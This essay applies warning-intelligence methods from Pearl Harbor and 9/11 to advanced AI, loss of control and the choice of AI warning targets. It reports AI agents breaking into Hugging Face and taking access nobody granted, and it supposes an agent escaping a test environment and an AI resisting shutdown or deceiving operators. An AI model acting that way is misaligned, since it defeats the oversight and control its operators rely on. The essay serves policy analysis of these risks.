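# Advanced AI as a Strategic Surprise: Using Warning Intelligence to Prepare Security Institutions

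## Strategic surprise, warning intelligence and advanced AI

A strategic surprise is an event or development that overturns the assumptions behind a state's plans and forces a major response. The standard American example is the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. After the Second World War, the United States built up warning intelligence to prevent another such surprise by alerting decision makers to serious threats while they still had time to act. In recent years, some analysts and former officials have argued that governments should apply warning intelligence to advanced AI. They want security agencies to imagine dangerous scenarios, choose signs to watch for, collect evidence on those signs, and prepare a response before the evidence is complete.

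Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, compared the AI incidents of summer 2026 to the warning signs that US agencies had before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Her article, *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), was carried by the Oman Observer that August. The incidents included a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. None caused serious harm, and she thinks people will find them easy to dismiss for exactly that reason.

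### The terms, using an invasion

Suppose a country plans its defence on the assumption that its larger neighbour cannot attack before May. Its warning staff list the steps the neighbour would have to take first: calling up reservists, moving armoured brigades to the border and stocking field hospitals. Each step is an *indicator*, a sign chosen in advance that would suggest a threat is developing. In February, a satellite photograph shows two brigades camped near the border. This is an *indication*, evidence that an indicator has appeared. Listing signs, watching for them and raising an alert as they appear is called *indications and warning*.

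Specialists in strategic warning distinguish indicators from indications. Cynthia Grabo worked on strategic warning for the US government from 1949 to 1980 and wrote its textbook on the subject. In *Anticipating Surprise*, Grabo (2002) defines an indicator as a known or theoretical step that an adversary should or may take in preparing for hostilities. An indication can be almost anything that seems to give some insight into what the adversary will do, even the absence of something. Keeping the two apart makes it harder for analysts to decide what counts as a sign only after they have seen it.

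The photograph reaches the staff along with rumours, speeches, a report of a winter exercise and a file of earlier troop movements that led to nothing. If the neighbour really is about to invade, the photograph is a *signal*, information that points to the coming event, and the irrelevant or misleading material around it is *noise*. The terms entered the study of surprise largely through the work on Pearl Harbor of Roberta Wohlstetter, a researcher at RAND, an American research organisation with long ties to the military. RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) still uses them to describe her theory. Signals are easy to tell from noise only afterwards. Until then, the winter exercise might be noise, or it might be the invasion force. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper from the Hoover Institution at Stanford, recall that Russia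 disguised its preparations for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as training.

If the brigades go home in March, the staff have raised a *false alarm*, but if they cross the border in February, the country has suffered a strategic surprise even though it had the photograph on file.

The neighbour might instead open the war by landing commandos at a civilian airport, after the staff had left airports off the list because nobody took the idea seriously. This is a *failure of imagination*, which means not considering a possible event seriously enough to look for it or plan for it. Decades before 9/11, the economist Thomas Schelling described something close to this in a foreword to Wohlstetter's book. In the foreword, which SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces, he worried less about unskilled reading of signals than about "a routine obsession with a few dangers that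 may be familiar rather than likely."

Grabo also distinguishes strategic from tactical warning, while admitting that strategic warning has no agreed definition. Strategic warning is a judgment that an attack is probable at some point, whether or not it is close. Analysts can sometimes make this judgment months ahead. Tactical warning comes when the attacking force is already moving toward its target, usually from radar or the front line. The case for treating AI as a warning problem rests almost entirely on strategic warning, because an agent working at machine speed may leave officials very little time between the tactical warning and the damage.

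Langan Riekhof and Lin call a surprise strategic only if it catches out someone responsible for the relevant policy and requires a major response. Their example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model shocked Washington in January 2025. Most AI researchers were not shocked, because Chinese publications and patents had shown the progress as it happened, but officials seldom talked to them. China watchers also failed to imagine that engineers cut off from the best chips might get round the problem with software. Langan Riekhof and Lin concede that their definition leaves some discretion, since policymakers partly decide whether a development is strategic by how they react to it. People can exploit that discretion to argue either that AI is a strategic matter or that it isn't.

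The traditional terms of warning intelligence do not fit AI perfectly. Grabo mostly confined warning intelligence to hostile states and, later, terrorists, all of whom plan what they do. This covers a rival government that builds a much stronger model, but an AI agent may get around its restrictions during a test without anyone intending harm. Langan Riekhof and Lin allow for such cases by recognising that technological surprises can happen without human intention. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) go further and redefine "indicators" and "indications". Their indicators are theoretical behaviours that would signal a potential loss of control, such as deceiving human operators, and their indications are documented evidence that AI systems have behaved that way.

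When warning indicators are rewritten for AI, one that stays blank is much less reassuring. An army that has not moved its brigades cannot invade tomorrow, but nobody knows what an AI system must do before people lose control of it.

### The four-step method

The clearest short statement of how to guard against surprise comes from the commission that the US government set up after the 2001 attacks. In the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, the eleventh chapter of its 2004 report, the commissioners explain that the intelligence community had worked on the problem since Pearl Harbor, with the Soviet Union mostly in mind. They had spoken to several leading practitioners. The methods came in many versions, but almost all seemed to share at least four elements:

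1. Think about how a surprise attack might come.
2. Identify telltale indicators connected to the most dangerous possibilities.
3. Collect intelligence on those indicators, where feasible.
4. Adopt defences against the most dangerous possibilities, "or at least trigger an earlier warning."

Each step depends on the one before it. The Commission uses flight training as an example. An agency that had thought through the use of hijacked airliners as weapons might have listed terrorists learning to fly large jets as an indicator, and someone would then have been looking for reports of it. Without the scenario, the agency would have had no reason to list that indicator, and a report of a suspicious student pilot would not have stood out from other reports.

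The phrase "where feasible" implies that some indicators cannot be collected. This matters a good deal for AI, because a few private companies hold much of the evidence. The fourth step calls for a defence that works or, failing that, an arrangement that gives officials more notice than they would otherwise have had. For some AI risks, more notice may be all anyone can offer at present.

The four steps take for granted that the policymaker receives the warning and understands that he has been warned. Grabo holds that until both happen, no warning exists. She describes a meeting where someone pointed out that analysts using indications had correctly forecast both the North Korean attack of 1950 and the Chinese intervention that followed. A newcomer replied that they couldn't have done a very good job, because no one had believed them.

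The sections below apply the four steps to AI in order, then cover how officials received the warning and what harm a mistaken one can do.

### AGI, agents and loss of control

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, though its exact definition is disputed. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, the essay by Mitre and Predd that opened a RAND series on the subject, describes AGI as human-level or superhuman cognition across a wide variety of tasks and calls the threshold "potentially unknowable." A warning staff watching for that threshold may therefore be unable to tell when AI crosses it. The term *transformative AI* depends less on a precise threshold. It means AI that would have very large effects on economies, militaries and societies, whether or not it counts as AGI. Mitre and Predd also emphasize effects in practice,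 since they expect changes on that scale regardless of when AI reaches the AGI threshold.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as running code or using websites, with little human direction. Unlike a chatbot that only explains a software bug, an agent can open the files, change the code, run the tests and try something else when they fail.

The usual measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. The time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. On METR's original chart, that length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's November 2026 update,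 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, and they were getting harder to measure. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, agents can now complete complex tasks that would take a person hours, days or even weeks.

Models do worse on tasks where success is hard to check. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

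Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate what models can do. Naam compared time horizons estimated from METR's work with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in those companies' own work. At a success rate of 80 percent, the benchmark-based estimate was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a serious objection to forecasts that use benchmark trends to predict when superhuman AI researchers will arrive. It is less reassuring about security, because an intrusion needs only one successful attempt, while an employer needs an agent that succeeds nearly every time. A company can also run many agents at once. According to Easterly, the agents that broke into Hugging Face took more than 17,000 actions before the platform contained them.

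*Loss of control* is the term whose definitions differ most. Here it means a state in which people can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what an AI system does. This is close to the wording of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who treat the state as hypothetical. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* sets a lower threshold, requiring only that human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Gruetzemacher (2026), who has drafted a framework for managing such incidents, uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition, under which a system operates outside anyone's control.

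A bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 defines loss of control far more broadly. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, a system meets the definition if it acts against human instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. Several incidents in the summer of 2026 fit that definition, but probably none fit the narrower one, because people eventually stopped the agents. Two officials could therefore look at the same incident and disagree about whether loss of control has already happened. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, complains that policymakers have to act without any shared understanding of what the phrase concretely means.

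The military example is also misleading because an invasion starts at an identifiable time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) says that loss of control would probably not happen overnight, and borrows Hemingway's line about going bankrupt gradually and then suddenly. If this is right, there may be no single moment for a warning to precede, and officials will have to decide at what point in a gradual process to act.

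### AI as the danger and AI as the tool

In discussions of AI and strategic warning, people often confuse warning about AI itself with using AI to produce warnings about wars, coups and terrorist attacks.

In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) treat AI as a tool for producing warnings. They found no current system that could reliably predict geopolitical events, and recommended that Britain and the United States build better data and models for the purpose. They mention AGI, but as something that might improve the forecasts. The phrase "failure of imagination" has also come to be used in discussing AI as a tool. AFCEA's *AI, Data-Sharing and Avoiding the Next 'Failure of Imagination'* applies it largely to what AI and better data-sharing could do for intelligence agencies.

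This confusion matters because an agency that buys AI software for its analysts can truthfully say it is working on AI and strategic warning, even if nobody there is responsible for watching for dangerous developments in AI. The discussion below covers only AI as a source of danger.

### Who uses the framing

The people who describe AI in these terms come mostly from the security world. RAND began its work on the geopolitics of AGI in December 2023. Mitre and Predd justify that work with reasoning any warning analyst would recognise. They accept that the timing is uncertain, but think that assuming AGI will not come would leave the United States intellectually bankrupt if it did. The Institute for Security and Technology has supplied the first set of AI indicators and warning levels, and one of its three authors is a former FBI supervisor who also served on the National Security Council staff.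 Langan Riekhof and Lin provide the broader theory of technological surprise. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot." The language has also reached Congress, though AI is often only one of several threats mentioned there. At a May 2026 hearing reported by New Kerala (2026), the committee chairman, Rick Crawford, said that the country was again in a "blinking red situation" and cited AI alongside quantum computing, cyber warfare and drones.

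It is still unclear whether warning intelligence helps security institutions take the risks of AI agents seriously. It gives officials a familiar routine for an unfamiliar threat and makes them write down in advance what would change their minds. But the routine was developed to detect enemies mobilising, so it may lead officials to look for an enemy when the problem is a faulty product, or to wait for a sign clear enough to settle the argument. The temptation to wait for such a sign is strong even among soldiers planning for ordinary wars. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article from the US Army War College, describes a planning session in which officers tried to define an unmistakable indicator of an impending conflict. Each officer gave a definition that the others contested, and after more than 90 minutes the debate was still growing more acrimonious.

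## What the Pearl Harbor and 9/11 reviews found, and what carries over to AI

Even for Pearl Harbor, historians and investigators have disagreed for more than sixty years about whether the United States had an unmistakable sign of the attack and ignored it. Planners who want such a sign tend to assume that earlier victims of surprise did. The disagreement matters for AI because each explanation of a past surprise leads to a different remedy, and a government that picks the wrong explanation may spend years improving something that already worked.

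### Pearl Harbor

The best-known explanation for the surprise at Pearl Harbor is that American officials had the evidence but could not pick it out from other reports. Wohlstetter, in *Pearl Harbor* (1962), found that the evidence was scattered across several government agencies. Some was lost among reports that Japan would advance south or into Siberia, some moved slowly through the bureaucracy, and secrecy rules kept some from the people who needed it. In her work at RAND, she found other possible targets, including the Panama Canal and the Philippines. Earlier false alarms had made Americans less alert, and planners had trouble believing that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

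*The intelligence failure of Pearl Harbor* (Kahn, 1991) argues that no intelligence pointed to Pearl Harbor. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, but Tokyo had not told its diplomats about the attack, and the codebreakers could not yet read the Japanese navy's main code. On this view, the United States failed to collect the evidence, so better analysts would not have found a warning. Northridge's *Pearl Harbor*, an article written for the CIA, also calls the Japanese fleet's presence "totally unsuspected", but puts more of the blame on national stereotypes and wishful thinking.

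Both accounts can be partly right. American officials had good evidence that Japan was about to start a war somewhere, but very little that it would start in Hawaii. The 9/11 Commission, looking to 1941 for precedents, mentions intercepts that "in retrospect" pointed to Japan examining Hawaii as a possible target.

A failure of imagination explains rather little about the surprise at Pearl Harbor. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, an air attack on the base had been a standard scenario in the annual US fleet exercises since 1928. In August 1941, a Honolulu newspaper reported in a headline that General Short, the Army commander in Hawaii, saw a danger of an air raid. This weakens the case that writing enough scenarios about AI will prevent a surprise.

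Six months after Pearl Harbor, the US Navy avoided a second surprise. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* describes how Joseph Rochefort's codebreakers in Hawaii spent months learning to read parts of the Japanese naval code. They concluded that Japan was about to attack Midway Island, and American planes sank four Japanese carriers there. Dahl, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), uses Midway to argue against Wohlstetter. He attributes the success to the codebreakers' specific information about the next attack and their admiral's willingness to believe them, rather than to any growth in imagination since December.

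### The signs before 9/11

The 9/11 Commission found failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The failure of imagination became the most famous, but the Commission's evidence shows that quite a few people had imagined aircraft as weapons. In 1995, a captured bomb plotter told Philippine authorities that he and his partner had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In 1999, security analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration listed a "suicide hijacking operation" as a possibility, but judged it unlikely because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas hit the Pentagon, but dropped the idea as unrealistic and a distraction from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea.

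Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism adviser, ran an exercise in 1998 in which terrorists flew a stolen Learjet full of explosives toward Washington. Pentagon officials said they could launch fighters but would have to ask the president for rules of engagement, and there was no mechanism for doing that. The exercise ended without a clear answer. These agencies had no way to turn an imagined attack into assigned work. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center never analysed how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon, so it never drew up indicators for that kind of attack.

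Officials failed to act on three of the best-known warning signs for different reasons. In July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to headquarters about the number of suspicious men attending flight schools in Arizona. He thought Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American aviation schools, and recommended that the FBI list the schools and contact them. The managers named on the memo did not see it until after the attacks, and the New York office, which also received it, took no action. The agent had a theory but no plot to report, so nobody had to treat the memo as urgent.

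The CIA had far more specific information about Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, two of the hijackers of the plane that hit the Pentagon. In January 2000, its officers tracked Mihdhar to an al-Qaeda meeting in Malaysia and learned that he had an American visa. By March, they knew that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. They did not ask for either man to be put on a watchlist until late August 2001, and the FBI then treated the search as routine and assigned it to one inexperienced agent. The CIA officers had been following a network abroad, and no one took charge of the case when the trail led into the United States. Officials also misunderstood the rules on sharing intelligence with criminal investigators.

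The intelligence reports of summer 2001 included the August briefing for President Bush titled "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US." Dahl (2020), in *Warnings Unheeded, Again*, points out that none of these reports referred to the actual plot. Most of the threats seemed to concern targets overseas. American posts abroad took extra precautions, while agencies at home had neither clear orders nor a plan.

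The 9/11 Commission's findings on policy, capabilities and management explain much of this. Between 1995 and 1999, the United States put vastly more effort into containing Serbia than into al-Qaeda. The intelligence agencies' last national estimate on terrorism before the attacks, in 1997, mentioned bin Laden in three sentences. The Counterterrorist Center did not set up a branch for strategic assessments until 2001, and the branch's chief started work on 10 September.

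### Hindsight bias

All this reads like a list of missed chances because the reader knows how it ended. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was after learning that it happened. Reviews of disasters are especially prone to it because investigators work backwards from the disaster.

Suppose an agency receives 50,000 threat reports in a year, and 20 of them bear on the plot that succeeds. Investigators will find those 20, which will look damning when read together. They have much less reason to look for the 20 reports that pointed just as clearly to a port attack that never happened. If the files held a thousand such clusters, with only one of them real, an analyst who believed every one would have been wrong 999 times. These numbers are invented, but the scale is plausible, since Clarke testified that warnings about terrorist threats ran to tens of thousands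 and probably hundreds of thousands.

In hindsight, the Phoenix memo looks like a near-prediction of the 9/11 attacks, but its author was more worried about someone planting a bomb on an airliner than about suicide pilots. The 9/11 Commission warned readers about this effect, writing that the path of what happened is "so brightly lit" that everything else falls into shadow. *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) takes from earlier work the puzzle that intelligence failures are inevitable even though accurate signals are always present before a major one. Hindsight may also explain part of this puzzle, because with enough reports on file, some will match whatever happens.

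Comparisons between 2001 and the AI incidents of 2026, such as Jen Easterly's, have the same problem. The signs from 2001 look compelling because the attacks followed, and nobody yet knows what will follow the Hugging Face break-in. It may be the start of something much worse, or it may be like the thousands of alarming reports that came to nothing and that no investigator had a reason to look up. A warning staff can partly guard against this problem by recording beforehand how likely it thinks each outcome is, then counting its wrong forecasts as well as its right ones.

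### Leaders who were warned, and plots that failed

The political scientist Richard Betts thinks reformers pay too much attention to analysts. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argues that the major failures come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. He later made the same case in *Surprise Attack*, using Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts.

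Leaders who dismiss warnings may be acting reasonably. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every forecast of war that reached him, and boasted, "I was only wrong twice." Betts also describes how Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, expected an attack in May 1973 that did not come, and lost credibility. When an attack was coming that October, he could no longer persuade his colleagues. Even a correct warning can discredit the person who gives it, since an attacker who learns that he has lost surprise may call off the attack.

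Betts concludes that no reorganisation can prevent every failure. He doubts the usual remedies, including worst-case analysis and appointing a devil's advocate, because leaders have little time for them or they cause new problems. Langan Riekhof and Lin nevertheless recommend a permanent devil's advocate for policymakers on technological surprise. They also want reviews to examine why leaders made no contingency plans, since blaming the warning excuses those leaders too easily. Betts's cases are a biased sample, because historians seldom write books about leaders who were right to dismiss a warning.

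Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, took the less common approach of studying unsuccessful attacks, and collected 176 failed terrorist plots against American targets between 1987 and 2010. The authorities or other outsiders foiled 128 of them, 89 of which were domestic. Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public played a part in 66 of those 89, while wiretaps and internet monitoring figured in only 11. In the plot against the Fort Dix army base, the plotters asked an electronics shop to make a DVD from a video that showed them firing weapons. A worried employee called the police, and the FBI placed two informants in the group.

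Dahl concludes from cases like this that attacks are stopped by precise information about a particular plot and decision makers willing to act on it, and that more imagination and broad strategic warning rarely help. In *Preventing Terrorist Attacks*, a 2008 policy brief for the Belfer Center, he also challenges the political scientist Amy Zegart, who sees organisational deficiencies as the root cause of 9/11. The agencies that failed to stop the 1993 World Trade Center bombing foiled a plot against other New York landmarks only months later. They had not been reorganised, but the bombing had made them look harder and made their superiors listen.

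Dahl's finding is the hardest of these to reconcile with treating AI as a warning problem, because most of what anyone can now say about loss of control is broad and strategic. He admits that the 2011 study looked only at plots that failed. Its data therefore cannot rule out that informants were just as common around plots that succeeded.

The data also leave out attacks that nobody planned because the target was too well protected. Locked, reinforced cockpit doors would have made the 9/11 hijackings much harder, even if nobody had known the date or the hijackers' names. Some protections against AI agents, such as limiting which systems an agent can reach, also work without advance knowledge of the details of an attack. Broad warning may be enough to justify such protections, even if it would never have led the FBI to Mihdhar and Hazmi.

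### What each explanation would mean for AI

Suppose that in 2028 an AI agent escapes from a company's test environment and disables a payment network for a week. A commission later finds that the company had described the same behaviour months earlier, in one of 400 incident reports that the government received that year. This would be the kind of failure Wohlstetter described, in which the government has the warning but doesn't recognise it among the other reports. To sort reports better, the government would need technical staff who can tell a serious report from a trivial one, and someone whose job is to compare them.

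If the description never left the company, the case would look more like Kahn's account of Pearl Harbor, and the commission would recommend collecting more intelligence. Dahl would add that the information has to be specific and may come from an ordinary person who notices something odd. The nearest equivalent to the shop employee is probably an engineer at an AI company or an outside security researcher.

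The commission might instead find that officials had good information about AI agents but had never considered what one could do to a payment network. It would then ask for more scenarios, with an agency responsible for acting on each. Or it might find that a minister had read an accurate warning and decided that it did not justify a fight with the industry. To prevent that, officials would have needed to agree beforehand who must act and on what evidence, because more sorting, collecting or imagining would not have helped.

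These remedies can conflict. Every new reporting duty adds noise, and every new scenario gives analysts more indicators to watch. Leaders who are more willing to act may act on a mistaken warning, as they did on the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. Governments therefore have to decide which failure is most likely. For AI systems that companies use internally, a shortage of evidence seems the most likely failure, because officials cannot sort or act on reports they never receive, although the best-documented AI surprise so far did not follow this pattern.

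### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame the surprise on officials' lack of contact with researchers and on China watchers' assumption that better AI always requires better hardware. DeepSeek's engineers had tailored their software to the chips they had, a decades-old technique that had become less common as computing power got cheaper.

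The public record supports part of this. DeepSeek had previewed a reasoning model in November 2024. In December, it released V3, the model on which it built R1, along with a technical report on its methods and training costs. Because this information was public, the surprise did not come from a lack of intelligence collection.

But investors had the same report for a month before they sold their shares, and many of them talk to AI researchers for a living, so contact with experts was evidently not enough. It is also hard to establish how calm the researchers were. Langan Riekhof and Lin support their claim that most were not shocked by citing a discussion among Stanford faculty from more than three weeks after the release. Hindsight bias is a reason to doubt people who recall afterwards that they saw something coming. Forecasts from 2024 would be much better evidence.

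Others disputed what the surprise had been. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that V3 roughly fit the existing trend of falling costs, and that the new element was a Chinese company getting there first. That April, the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China alleged that DeepSeek had copied capabilities from American models and relied on large numbers of restricted Nvidia chips. If the committee was right, Washington's belief that China depended on American technology was less mistaken than the Hoover paper implies. Officials would have needed intelligence on chip shipments and copying, which patents don't contain. Amodei and the committee both favoured strict export controls, so they had reasons to prefer these accounts.

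Whichever account is right, it is hard to name a decision that an earlier warning would have changed. The United States already restricted chip exports to China, and R1 appeared on the day of a presidential inauguration, when few of the people who would have to respond had settled into their jobs. On balance, the case supports Wohlstetter and Betts more than Kahn, because the information was available but its meaning was unclear, and those in charge were busy with other things.

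### Where the comparison with surprise attack breaks down

Attackers make plans, and those plans leak. Rochefort's codebreakers and the FBI's informants succeeded because people had already decided to do something and had to communicate about it. The same is true when a rival government builds a dangerous AI system or a criminal group misuses one. But when an AI agent causes harm that no one intended, there may be no plan to discover and no date to predict until the agent is already acting. Analysts also can't use one of their standard techniques, working through the problem from the enemy's side.

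Japan hid its fleet in the Pacific, whereas American companies build many of the most capable AI systems at home and publish a good deal about them, which makes some evidence much easier to get. But American intelligence agencies mostly look abroad, and the law limits what they may do at home. Dahl acknowledged in the Belfer Center brief that his remedy for terrorism, more domestic intelligence, required a serious debate about civil liberties. Applying it to technology companies would require a similar debate. Another difference from 1941 is that governments want these companies to succeed.

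Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, as they did about al-Qaeda before 9/11. In a note written a week before the attacks, Clarke described one school of thought that treated the group as a nuisance that killed about 20 Americans every 18 to 24 months, and another that saw it as the spearhead of a much larger movement. The 9/11 Commission criticised the government for never forcing this dispute into the open, which a national intelligence estimate might have done. Governments could bring the disagreement about AI into the open in the same way. However, both sides of the al-Qaeda dispute knew that the group had killed Americans and wanted to kill more, whereas some AI experts doubt that loss of control will ever happen.

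Supporters of the warning approach can reply that analysts have adapted it before. *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy* extends the theory of surprise to events that no state leads, and Langan Riekhof and Lin extend it to technologies. Computer security also uses indicators, called "indicators of compromise", such as the address of a server that attackers are known to use. But these mostly show that an intruder has already got in, so they give defenders much less advance notice than the indicators used in warning intelligence.

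Pandemics are the closest precedent, since a virus has no intentions and no planned date of attack. Dahl reports that ProMED and HealthMap, two disease-monitoring systems, were among the first in the West to report the outbreak that became COVID-19. American disease surveillance was weaker and missed the virus while it was spreading at low levels in early 2020. On 23 January, President Trump's intelligence briefer told him that the virus did not appear very deadly.

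In 2020, Dahl thought the intelligence agencies had done well at reporting what they knew. By 2023, he had concluded in Just Security that they did little more than repeat public information, some of it misleading. The adapted method worked best where specialists had built systems for detecting disease, and worst where spy agencies treated disease as one more threat. That is an argument for putting people who test AI models at the centre of any AI warning system, though they would have less experience to draw on than the disease specialists, who had already learned from SARS and Ebola.

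## Deciding which AI surprise to warn of

Disease monitors look, roughly, for an illness that is spreading where it shouldn't be, but people who watch for dangers from AI haven't agreed on what to look for. The 9/11 Commission's method starts with thinking about how a surprise might come. The arrival of AGI is a poor choice for this, even though it is the obvious candidate, because experts disagree about where the threshold for AGI lies, AI may not cross it on any particular date, and officials would not know what to do if it did.

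### Why "AGI arrives" is a poor target

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

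If a US agency had made the arrival of AGI its warning target, its staff would have had to decide that day whether to alert the White House. The White House would have asked what it should do, and it is hard to think of a good answer.

A precise test would not have helped much. AGI Society compares Astra with several tests researchers have proposed, including ARC-AGI-3, in which a model must work out the goal in unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the organisers' standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. If an agency had set its threshold at 90 percent, whether Astra passed would have depended on which software was used.

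The definitions differ even more than the scores. METR cites one from 1997 work on international security, which covers AI usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and the AI researcher François Chollet defines it by how efficiently a system learns new skills. These differences used to matter less, according to Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member. If AI had improved evenly, it would have met all the definitions at about the same time. But it has improved very unevenly, so years may pass between meeting one definition and the next. Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" and thinks today's best systems are already inside it. By early 2026, several serious people had said that AGI was already here, while others still put it a decade or more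 away.

Even a warning staff that sticks to one definition might have no date to warn about. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) sets out the choices that Washington and Beijing would face in four phases, from when both are pursuing AGI to when both have it. It concedes that the phases might blur together, because the emergence of AGI may be "neither discrete nor observable."

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, go further and argue that a company's declaration of AGI is "not an actionable event". They contrast it with the first nuclear weapons, whose explosion left no doubt that they worked and which quickly affected the war. They also note that OpenAI's 2018 definition is more about the state of the world than about an AI system. Whether AI outperforms medical researchers, for instance, depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients. An agency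 using that definition could confirm AGI only after AI had spread through the economy, which is much too late for a warning.

Narayanan and Kapoor's wider argument is less convincing. They distinguish an AI system's capability, meaning what tasks it can solve, from its power, meaning what people allow it to affect, and they expect people to keep its power in check. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face used their capability to get access that nobody had given them, so people do not fully control how much power a capable system gets. Although they are prominent sceptics about AGI, Narayanan and Kapoor also want early warning of a narrower development, AI that improves itself at a rapidly increasing speed, which they note the definitions of AGI don't capture.

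A usable warning target names an event, someone it would affect and a decision someone has to make. "AGI by 2028" names only a vague event, and without a decision attached it is a forecast rather than a warning. A more usable target would be "By next winter, AI agents will be able to shut down a regional power grid without human help, and the energy secretary must decide whether to order grid operators to take their control systems off the internet." The claim may be wrong, but analysts can look for evidence of it, and the energy secretary knows which decision it is meant to inform.

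### RAND's five problems

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, came close to such a target in testimony to a Senate subcommittee that March. He asked what the US government would do if a leading AI company announced that its next model could produce, on demand, the equivalent of a million programmers as good as the top 1 percent of humans. Most estimates put the number of programmers worldwide in the tens of millions, so the top 1 percent would number only in the hundreds of thousands. Mitre warned that such a model could significantly disrupt the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace. He left the government's decision open, but officials might ask the company to delay the release while software makers used the model to find and fix flaws in their own products.

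Mitre drew his testimony from a paper he and Joel Predd had published at RAND a month earlier. They set out five problems that AGI could cause for national security.

They call the first *wonder weapons*. AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive advantage, such as a tool that finds holes in an enemy's computer defences so well that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike", which leaves the enemy unable to strike back. In a later talk, Mitre mentioned another candidate, a tool that accurately predicts how complex situations will turn out. SMA's summary of the talk, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), adds that no such tools existed at the time.

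*Systemic shifts* come from adoption rather than invention. A country that adopts AI throughout its armed forces may gain more than the country that built it first. Mitre lists some military balances that could change, including the one between hiding and finding. If AI could pick out submarines from ocean sensor data, for example, countries that keep their nuclear missiles at sea would have to rethink how they deter an attack.

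The problem of *empowered nonexperts* concerns people who want to build a dangerous weapon but don't know how. AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that explains each step and puts it in context. Mitre concedes that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is very different from building one. He thinks AI agents may make it easier to get from one to the other, since they can carry out some of the tasks.

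RAND uses *artificial entities with agency* to mean AI that acts independently enough to count as a player in world affairs. Mitre's example is a system with advanced programming skills that can "break out of the box" and operate across the internet. It might be misaligned, meaning it acts in ways its designers or operators did not intend. In the extreme case, it would resist being turned off because it could not achieve its objectives once shut down.

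The last problem is *instability*. Countries and companies racing to build AGI might stumble into a conflict, and their beliefs about each other's progress could matter as much as the progress itself.

Mitre also warned that progress on one problem may undermine progress on another. For example, if the Pentagon responded to the risk of a systemic shift by installing AI agents throughout its networks as fast as it could, it would have many more places where an agent could do something nobody intended.

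Nearly all of RAND's list still applies if "an AI system" replaces "AGI". A chatbot that is excellent at biology and hopeless at everything else could still be a malicious mentor. The list is therefore more useful for choosing warning targets than its title implies, but it needs more detail first, because it describes the kinds of harm that might come and mostly leaves out who would notice them and how soon.

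### When in a technology's life the surprise comes

Langan Riekhof and Lin define a *strategic technological surprise* as a strategic surprise that comes from technology and alters a strategic domain. They sort these surprises by when they occur in a technology's life.

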